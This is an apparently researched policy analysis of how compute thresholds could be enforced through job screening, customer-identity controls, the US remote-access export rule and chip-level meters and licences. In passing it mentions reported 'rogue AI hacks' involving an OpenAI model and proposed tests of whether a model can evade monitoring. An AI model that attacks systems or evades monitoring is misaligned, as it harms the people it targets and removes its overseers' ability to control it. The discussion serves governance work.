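A platform needs to check twice whether a job is training, because telemetry is available only after the job is admitted. At submission, the platform can use size, history and the declaration to decide whether to admit the job. During the run, it can compare the telemetry with the declaration.

The delay matters little when a training run consists of many jobs. In the earlier example, each job used 4,096 H100s for 48 hours. Such a job performs about 6 × 10^21 operations in an hour, or 0.06% of the EU threshold. The platform can therefore wait until the program has finished loading its data, collect an hour of readings, and still classify the job long before the run could cross the threshold. It should repeat the check every few hours, because a job can switch from one kind of work to another.

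If the readings conflict with the declaration, the platform should normally question the customer and hold the next job, but let the current one continue. Automatic termination would destroy legitimate work with a false-positive rate of even a few per cent, and the current job will end within two days anyway. The platform could reserve termination for cases where the project is already close to the threshold and the customer cannot explain the conflict.

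Checking a job while it runs matters more on rented machines, because there may be no later job for the provider to hold, but it is also harder. If the customer controls all the software on a machine, the provider may be unable to collect readings from the chips. It would then have to use power draw and network traffic, or require access to the readings in the contract. If the customer could alter the readings, the provider would need tamper-proof measurements or sensors outside the chip.

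Any classifier will also need regular updates. Heim and colleagues warn that the signature of training depends on the model's design, the training method and the hardware, all of which change. An operator can get new labelled examples from customers who openly declare their training.

On a batch cluster, the platform can store the result of each check in the project's record and use it when the project next submits a job. The platform then has to admit only the first job of a run without evidence from the hardware.

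## Which AI work would the check miss?

Job screening misses any training run on machines that the developer controls, because no outside operator sees the jobs. Most frontier training happens on machines that serve a single developer. Screening also misses models trained with less compute than the threshold, however capable they are, and many of the most capable models of 2026 needed less compute than outsiders had assumed.

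### Clusters that serve one developer

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divided the large suppliers of AI computing into scientific supercomputers, private clusters and public clouds. It found that private clusters and public clouds had powered most of the generative AI boom. Few scientific supercomputers had a design suited to training AI models.

Companies have since come to own most of the hardware. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated from data on 500 machines that companies held about 80% of the total performance in 2025, up from about 40% in 2019. That figure measures ownership, so it includes cloud machines that anyone can rent. It is hard to say how much large-scale training happens on shared queues, because developers rarely publish where they train their models and cloud companies keep secret how many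 chips they have. None of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could say how many GPUs a cloud region holds.

The largest known clusters suggest that the share on independent queues is small. In early 2025, the AI company xAI was running about 200,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus, its own data centre in Memphis. Later that year, Amazon announced that Anthropic was using Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Amazon chips. Amazon operates that hardware and can meter it, but it deals with one customer under a long contract, and Anthropic's engineers decide which jobs run.

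Ansari notes that cloud providers' records do not cover hardware on a developer's premises, so at Colossus xAI could only check itself.

Governments also differ in how many platforms they can reach. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that only nine of the 187 data-centre regions run by six large cloud companies offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. More countries host such chips now, but a country without them has no jobs to screen. One interviewee thought that any smuggled chips in China were probably in private clusters, since a public cloud that offered them openly would risk its business with Nvidia. If so, a check on shared platforms would miss the developers using smuggled chips, who have more to hide than most.

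### How long public machines would need

The table shows how long some of the largest national supercomputers would take to reach each threshold if one project had the whole machine, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus is included for comparison.

| Machine | AI chips (approximate) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,400 Nvidia GH200 | 54 days | 540 days |
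| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 Nvidia GH200 | 27 days | 270 days |
| Frontier, United States | 37,600 AMD MI250X | 20 days | 200 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 12 days | 120 days |
| Colossus, xAI | 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.5 days | 15 days |

The GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU about as fast as an H100. At 25% utilisation, which is closer to what many real jobs achieve, every time in the table would be 60% longer.

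Public projects rarely get a whole machine. With a quarter of JUPITER, a project would need about seven weeks to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and 16 months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. The EU threshold is therefore within reach on these machines, but the American one is almost out of reach. The largest Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, was trained on Alps with 15 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly two-thirds of the EU threshold.

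The centre would already know about a project that large from its application for computing time. Screening would still help if the project grew beyond what the application described or turned out to be training something else.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the first clear indication of how much computation the company's models use. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many took "considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). These figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

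Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that recent progress owed much to better algorithms.

A platform that enforced the American threshold would have admitted every job for a model below 10^26. If it had set its review level at a tenth of the threshold, it would have asked for a declaration once total compute passed 10^25, then let the work continue. The regulator might have learned that the model existed, but the developer would have had no duty under the threshold for that model.

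A compute threshold may already have kept a law from applying to a hack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's attorney general is suing the company over attacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. McCandlish blames the gap in coverage on the 10^26 threshold. He also says that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his explanation is weaker evidence about OpenAI's model than Kaplan's figures are about Claude.

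### Efficiency gains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year as developers find more efficient methods.

To get this figure, they first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship between a model's capability and its training compute:

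```
capability = k × log(training operations) + b
```

k is how much capability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models within a family share their methods and data and differ mainly in size. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6.

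The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the gain at about threefold a year.

The table applies three of these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
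|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20× | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

At the middle rate, a run that needs 30,000 H100s for about three months today would need about 830 of them two years from now. Many more platforms could host it, and none would have reason to treat it as a frontier run.

Better methods also make the largest runs more capable, so a fixed threshold can still cover the most advanced models if their developers keep using more computation. But it will miss older capabilities once developers can reproduce them with computation below the threshold, and a capability that helps someone attack a computer network doesn't become safer after two years.

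backslashN considers Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and Nesov guesses that the strongest ones took more than 10^26 operations.

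### Capability added after the main run

The main training run, or pretraining, teaches a language model to predict text. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was about 14%.

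Fine-tuning can escape screening because it takes so little compute. If a customer downloads a model that took 10^25 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 1% as many, the job uses 10^23 operations, a tenth of the review level in the earlier EU example. That would take 128 H100s about 23 days, and the platform would never ask for the declaration that might have revealed the original model. The request would look the same whether the customer was adapting the model to medical records or stripping out its safeguards.

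Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, creates a similar gap because the small model gains some of the larger one's capability with a fraction of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because these models distort the relationship between compute and capability.

Reinforcement learning has changed most since Heim and Koessler wrote. Kaplan compared OpenAI models by their pretraining loss (the error in predicting text, where lower is better) and by Anthropic's version of a general capability index. A second report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the numbers:

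| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored well below o3. Ho and colleagues' separate scale gives the same order, with o3 ahead of GPT-4o by more than a year's worth of frontier progress.

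These numbers are evidence against Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to judge a model by its pretraining alone. They are weaker evidence against the thresholds now in law, because the EU and California also count reinforcement learning. Loss does not measure computation, so the comparison does not show how many operations OpenAI used to turn its pretrained models into o1 and o3.

### Heavy computation at inference

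A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also run many attempts at the same problem and keep the best, or set up teams of agents that work for days.

A 500-token answer from the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes about 100 times as many operations. A thousand such attempts take about 2 × 10^19 operations.

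None of this adds to the model's training total, except under the EU rule when the output becomes training data. A platform that correctly classified the job as inference would admit it, even if the job occupied 10,000 chips. To cover such work, a government would need a separate rule on how much computation a customer may use for a given purpose.

California's governor has recommended that the state gain the power to cap how much computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research, according to Wiblin. The legislature has yet to consider this. A platform operator could total the chip-hours for such a cap, but would have to ask the customer which agents were doing AI research and which were doing other work, such as fixing a bank's software. Much of the research would also run on developers' own clusters, which the check would not cover.

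### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that more computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. They accept that each of these relationships is loose and that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". But compute can be measured early and by outsiders, and it is hard to game, because a developer with fixed methods can't reduce it without getting a worse model. Capability tests track risk better but come later.

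They would therefore use compute to decide which developers must report and test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards are needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against using compute thresholds directly for high-stakes decisions. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar filter in ecological risk assessments. It first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail.

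This argument also limits how a platform should use the compute figure. The screening rule described earlier rejects a job over the threshold only if a required document is missing. A platform that refused all such jobs as too dangerous would be relying on compute in a way that even defenders of compute thresholds reject.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what thresholds are for. They expected the relationship to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, and they distinguished efficiency gains, which they considered natural progress, from evasion.

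Their reply works well when a filter flags a harmless model, because the developer does some unnecessary testing and the regulator moves on. It works less well when a filter lets through a model that needed scrutiny, because no test follows. Kaplan's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 would make this second kind of error, and the model would go untested whether the developer was evading the rule or had simply become more efficient. Heim and Koessler did foresee that a high threshold could miss risky models, and they proposed updating it and combining it with other measures.

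### Lowering the threshold

Anthropic supported SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, but called that number a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, McCandlish said. He expects the change to bring more Claude models under the rules, which implies that some of them took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

Others want to raise the EU's threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to set it at 10^26 and review it periodically. Heim and Koessler write that a regulator might raise a threshold because experience may show that the models just above it pose little risk, and because more small companies cross it as computation gets cheaper.

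Each tenfold reduction in the review level greatly increases the number of customers a platform has to question. JUPITER can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations a year at 40% utilisation. Dividing that by the review level gives the largest number of projects that could reach that level in a year.

| Legal threshold | Review level | H100s that reach it in a year | Most JUPITER projects that could reach it in a year |
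|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 800 | 30 |
| 10^25 | 10^24 | 80 | 300 |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 8 | 3,000 |

The real numbers would be lower, because a few large projects take up much of the computing time on most machines. Many of the extra projects would be simulations, since the estimate counts any use of the chips. A centre could probably handle 300 declarations a year by adding a question to its application form. If it required 3,000, it would be questioning groups that use a single server.

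Lowering the threshold once also helps only for a limited time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. To keep pace for two years, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 to about 2.8 × 10^23. A platform whose review level was a tenth of that would have to question anyone who kept three H100s busy for a year.

Anthropic's proposal avoids most of this by applying the lower number only to large developers. Few users of a national supercomputer would count as large developers, so the platform could clear nearly all of the 300 projects by checking who runs them. But the rules would not cover a small company with very efficient methods.

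The other proposed measures are harder for a platform to use. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers base shared safety standards on how well their models predict text. Kaplan prefers a combination that includes capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. A scheduler can't calculate any of these from a job request, so the platform would need the results from the developer or an auditor.

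## How does job screening compare with controls on accounts?

Account controls apply to the customer, not to individual jobs. An operator that adds up everything a customer uses will notice a large training run even if the customer splits it into many jobs, but it learns little about what any one job is for. Lawmakers have gone further with account controls than with job screening, and since November 2026 a US export rule has limited how much computing power some foreign customers can rent.

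### Verify, count, warn, suspend

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published an early design for account-level control in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They adapted the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations, and it would work roughly like this:

1. The provider identifies customers likely to cross the threshold. Most will be obvious from the start, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team.
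2. It collects the company's registration details, its directors' names and its tax number. It also identifies every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it.
3. It checks these details against government registries and asks what the computing power is for.
4. If a customer's needs are not known in advance, it converts billed chip-hours into operations and keeps a running total.
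5. It issues warnings at set fractions of the threshold, such as 50% and 80%.
6. If the customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, it cuts off access.

A customer who passes the checks can continue past the threshold. The provider would report customers who match a high-risk profile, such as those on a sanctions list or with an unclear source of money. A government could also add conditions, such as proof of safety practices.

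The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so the warnings would come at 3.5 million and 5.6 million H100-hours. A customer with 4,096 H100s would get the second warning on day 57 and reach the threshold two weeks later. With 30,000 H100s, the second warning would come after about eight days, leaving two days to complete the checks. The warnings therefore suit customers whose use grows slowly, and the provider should verify very large customers before they start.

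Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, because most would use either far less compute or far more. That is probably truer of the American threshold of 10^26 operations than of the EU's, which a company can now reach with about 2,900 H100s in 100 days.

An account total also overstates the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim note that a project's total compute can be two to four times what the final training run used, because developers repeat and refine their work. An account that has used 10^25 operations may therefore contain no model trained with more than 5 × 10^24.

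An order usually specifies how the chips are connected as well as how many are needed, which gives the provider a clue to their purpose. Further evidence can be hard to get because some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

Banking history suggests that such a scheme needs real penalties. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers.

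### The US proposal of January 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have written part of this into law. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce would have set the technical definition of such a model.

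According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty to report would have applied when a provider had "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability that training was under way. Wilful blindness could count as such awareness. A provider would therefore not have needed proof of the training.

The proposed rule does not appear to have been finalized. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted. Its requirement to report training runs was based on Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, but its identity checks were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021.

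The consultation showed that providers know little about ordinary customers. Commenters told the department that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, although they normally require an email address and a payment method. One customer could easily open two accounts with different email addresses and cards.

Cloud companies' main objection was that dishonest customers would lie about who they are. Voci (2024) wrote to the department for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include global cloud companies. He argued that attackers can easily falsify their identities and often use stolen credentials, so they look like legitimate American customers. He added that small providers would struggle with the cost, and that American companies would be at a disadvantage because foreign providers generally do not verify identity.

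Voci was writing mainly about hackers who rent a few servers for a short time, sometimes with prepaid cards. His objection is weaker for frontier training, because a customer who needs 7 million chip-hours has to negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill. It still applies to shell companies and stolen accounts.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required operators to have written procedures for any customer using enough computing resources to train a covered model. Covered models were mainly those that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

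The operator would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train such a model. Under the July 2024 version of the bill, the operator would also have had to collect basic administrative information, log the internet addresses and times of each access, and be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or run the customer's models (Foley & Lardner, 2024). A California State Assembly committee called these "know your customer" requirements.

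The bill defined a computing cluster as machines connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 40,000 H100s falls short of that threshold even in 8-bit arithmetic (without sparsity), yet at 40% of its 16-bit peak it could perform 10^26 operations in about 73 days. Its operator could therefore have hosted a covered training run without any of these duties.

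### The US rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced an interim final rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule took effect on publication three days later, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented them in data centres elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia.

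The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The National Law Review (2026) notes that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

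TPP is a chip's peak speed, in 10^12 operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes:

```
H100 in 16-bit arithmetic: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP
H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:  1,979 × 8  = 15,832 TPP
12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 H100s
```

Halving the length of the numbers doubles an H100's speed. The two changes cancel out, so the operator does not need to know which number format the customer uses. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72 each, also exceed the limit.

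Splitting the chips between sites does not necessarily avoid the limit, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centres". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and a digital link between them is enough. The total also appears to cover all the listed companies that use a data centre, so ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit.

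The rule relies heavily on customer checks. A chip supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any customer has a direct or indirect owner in a listed country. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule also covers an intermediary that rents the chips itself and trains models for a company from a listed country.

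A data centre operator that starts to provide access above the limit needs authorisation, even if it did not import the chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence if they want to continue. That period ends on 17 February 2027.

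The exception for recommender systems requires the operator to know what the chips are used for. A data centre needs no licence if it provides the computing power only for a system "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

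A recommender system is a trained AI model, so an operator that recognises a job as training still would not know whether the exception applies. The operator would probably have to rely on the customer's declaration and contract, with occasional audits.

### Capacity held and operations used

The export rule limits how much computing capacity a customer can hold at one time. A compute threshold counts the operations that go into a model, however long they take. The two can be compared by calculating how long a customer just at the export limit would need to cross a threshold:

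```
speed at 40% utilisation = 758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
time to 10^25 FLOP = 386 days
time to 10^26 FLOP = 10.6 years
```

At 25% utilisation, reaching the EU threshold would take about 20 months. The export limit therefore slows a frontier training run but does not cap its eventual size. This limit is close to the rate limit implied by Seferis and Fist's work, under which a hidden run of 10^26 operations would take four years even at peak speed.

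For customers covered by the export rule, the two kinds of limit can give opposite results:

| Customer's use | Operations at 40% utilisation | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for one day | 3.4 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| 700 H100s for three years | 2.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s for 60 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

A capacity limit is much easier to administer than a cumulative threshold. The operator doesn't have to estimate utilisation or keep records for years, and a customer gains nothing by dividing a run into daily jobs. Kubernetes quotas, which are too weak to enforce a cumulative threshold, would suit a capacity limit.

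A capacity limit applies regardless of how long the capacity is used or for what purpose, so it also catches short experiments and inference. That may be acceptable for an export rule that applies to companies from particular countries. But if a government applied the same limit to every customer, it would affect many companies whose models are far below any compute threshold.

### Whether BIS has the authority

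The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports and re-exports of goods, software and technology, and over their transfer within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Under the new rule, when the use of an installed chip changes from permitted to prohibited, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country.

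The dispute is about whether a chip can be "transferred" when it stays in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale find it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The licence for new shipments looks legally safer than the duties on existing data centres, because a new shipment crosses a border.

BIS also maintains that a 2023 control already covered rentals in which a listed company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke that rule should disclose the violation. The National Law Review objects that the rule did not expressly mention computing services, and calls the new interpretation retroactive.

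The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by explicitly letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not passed it. When senators introduced their own version in December 2025, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) stated that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access.

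Critics of the rule can point out that BIS supported the bill, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power. Defenders can reply that Congress sometimes clarifies a power that an agency already has.

The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence package.

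### Four cases

The table compares an account control of the kind Egan and Heim propose with a job check that uses the customer's declaration but has no record of earlier jobs.

| Case | Job check | Account control |
|---|---|---|
| A run split into daily jobs | Misses it if each job looks small | Catches it from the running total |
| Several accounts with one owner | Misses it | Catches it if the provider finds the common owner |
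| A stolen account | Can catch a job that does not match the declaration | Usually misses it at first |
| A trusted customer with one unapproved job | Can catch it before it starts | Misses it |

Suppose a customer trains one model on 4,096 H100s and submits a new job each day. Each job performs about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, a seventieth of the EU threshold, so a limit on single jobs wouldn't catch the run. An account control adds the jobs together, and the total passes 80% of the threshold during the 58th job. A scheduler can also enforce a cumulative limit, but that is an account control applied when jobs are submitted.

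Suppose that one person controls five companies, each with its own account, and each company uses 2.1 × 10^24 operations to train part of the same model. Each account uses only about a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25, so none triggers a warning, and a check on each job finds nothing unusual. If the provider learns that the same person controls all five companies, it can add up their use and find that the total is over the threshold.

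The check fails if the owner registers the accounts in other people's names. It can also fail if the five accounts are with different providers, since each provider has only its own records. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, but warn that US competition law may restrict this. One technique they suggest is private set intersection, which would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

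The identity check also has to come early enough. In Egan and Heim's design, the full check starts near the threshold, which none of the five accounts reaches. To catch this case, a provider would need basic ownership information from much smaller customers. For example, it could ask for the owner's name at a tenth of the threshold and save more intrusive questions for later.

Someone who steals an account inherits its approval, because the real customer has already passed the identity check. If the thief runs 2,000 H100s for two days, the account total rises by only 1.4 × 10^23 operations. A job check can hold the job because it does not match the customer's declared project, and staff can then phone the customer. This fails if the thief copies the reference number of an approved project. The platform could make this kind of misuse harder by requiring a second person at the customer's company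 to confirm any unusually large job.

A thief is unlikely to complete a frontier training run on a stolen account. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations would add about $14 million to the victim's bill, which the victim would probably notice. Stolen accounts are a greater danger for work that needs too little computation for either control to flag it by size, such as removing a model's safeguards.

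The case for job screening is strongest when the customer is a large AI developer that has passed every identity check. Its account has been above the threshold for months because it trains many models, so the provider no longer learns anything from the warnings at 50% and 80%. Now the developer wants to run an unapproved job, the two extra days of training that would take the earlier 200-billion-parameter model over the EU threshold. The job would hardly change the account's total.

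A job check can compare the new request with the declaration for that model. If the declared total is used up, the platform holds the job and asks for an updated figure or proof that the developer has notified the Commission. The check would miss the job if the developer attributed it to another approved project, unless readings from the running hardware contradicted that claim.

Wrongly holding one job also does less harm than wrongly suspending the developer's account. The developer's other work can continue during a hold, whereas a suspension may interrupt other training runs and services that answer the public's questions.

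On rented machines, where the customer runs its own scheduler, the provider never sees the unapproved job and has only the account control.

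## How does job screening compare with controls in hardware?

Job screening works only if the platform operator is honest. The operator writes the rule, keeps the records and decides which jobs to hold, so a dishonest operator could run a job it should have held and delete it from the log. The problem is worst where a developer owns the data centre and would be checking itself. People who propose hardware controls want a check that still works in that case.

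The chip readings that a platform uses to classify jobs pass through software that the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls a server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on its GPUs, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its use. An honest operator can still rely on the counters, but an inspector checking a dishonest one needs either a chip that protects its own measurements or a sensor that the operator cannot touch.

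Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The table covers those that matter most for a compute threshold.

| Mechanism | What it measures or limits | Who must cooperate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | Operations the chip performs | Chip designer | Requires R&D |
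| Licence that expires | Whether the chip runs at full speed | Chip designer and a licensing authority | Requires R&D |
| Signed report from the chip | Which software the chip is running | Chip designer and data-centre operator | Requires R&D for use against a dishonest operator |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Chip designer and data-centre operator | Near-term |
| Bandwidth limit | Data that leaves a group of chips | Chip designer, or data-centre operator and inspectors | Speculative on the chip, near-term in outside equipment |
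| Power sensor | Electricity the chips draw | Data-centre operator, who must admit the inspectors | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for recognising AI |

### Meters and licences on the chip

A meter on the chip would count operations directly, so nobody would have to guess the utilisation. Ansari describes three designs. The cheapest would adapt the counters that H100s already have, but engineers built those for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. A second design, by James Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

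The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the processor's secrets if someone opens it. All instructions and data would pass through this processor. It is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

An allowance could work as a licence. If a regulator issued allowances of 10^20 operations, an H100 at 40% utilisation would use one up in about three days and then need another. A run of 10^26 operations would take a million allowances, and the regulator could stop it at any point by refusing to issue more. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already uses a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

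A meter counts the operations on each chip, but the legal threshold applies to the operations used for each model. Thirty thousand chips that each use 33 allowances may have trained one frontier model or a thousand small ones. Even with perfect meters, a regulator would have to work out which operations belong to the same model, just as a cloud provider does with jobs. The guarantee processor might help, because its designers want it to keep a verifiable record of the computation behind each model without counting anything twice, but it is also the most complicated of the three designs.

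Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these hardware controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started now, the controls would be ready in 2032 at the earliest. By then, even if training became only three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2 × 10^23, so the thresholds would probably be quite different.

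Adding a secure processor to existing chips would avoid the wait for new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. Seventeen months later, Ansari still put it in the research category.

Licences also let whoever issues them switch off another country's data centres, and better engineering won't remove this political objection. Some designers would require several governments to agree before a chip shuts down, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

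### Signed reports

Attestation is a more modest approach in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer fused into it. The H100 can already do this, and cloud customers use it to check that nobody has tampered with a machine before they put confidential data on it.

A developer could in principle use attestation to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without showing anyone the model, but Ansari reports that the secure mode on current GPUs does not cover work spread over several chips, so it cannot be used for any large training run. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have broken Nvidia's secure mode at low cost, and that Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. An operator that owns the building has plenty of time to carry out a physical attack.

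Monfared and colleagues tested a way to check whether a GPU is busy without trusting the GPU itself. The inspector sends it a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is doing other work. This can show that a supposedly idle chip is in use, but not what it is doing or for whom, and the puzzles themselves use time and electricity. The researchers present the timings as rough indicators, not proof.

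### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

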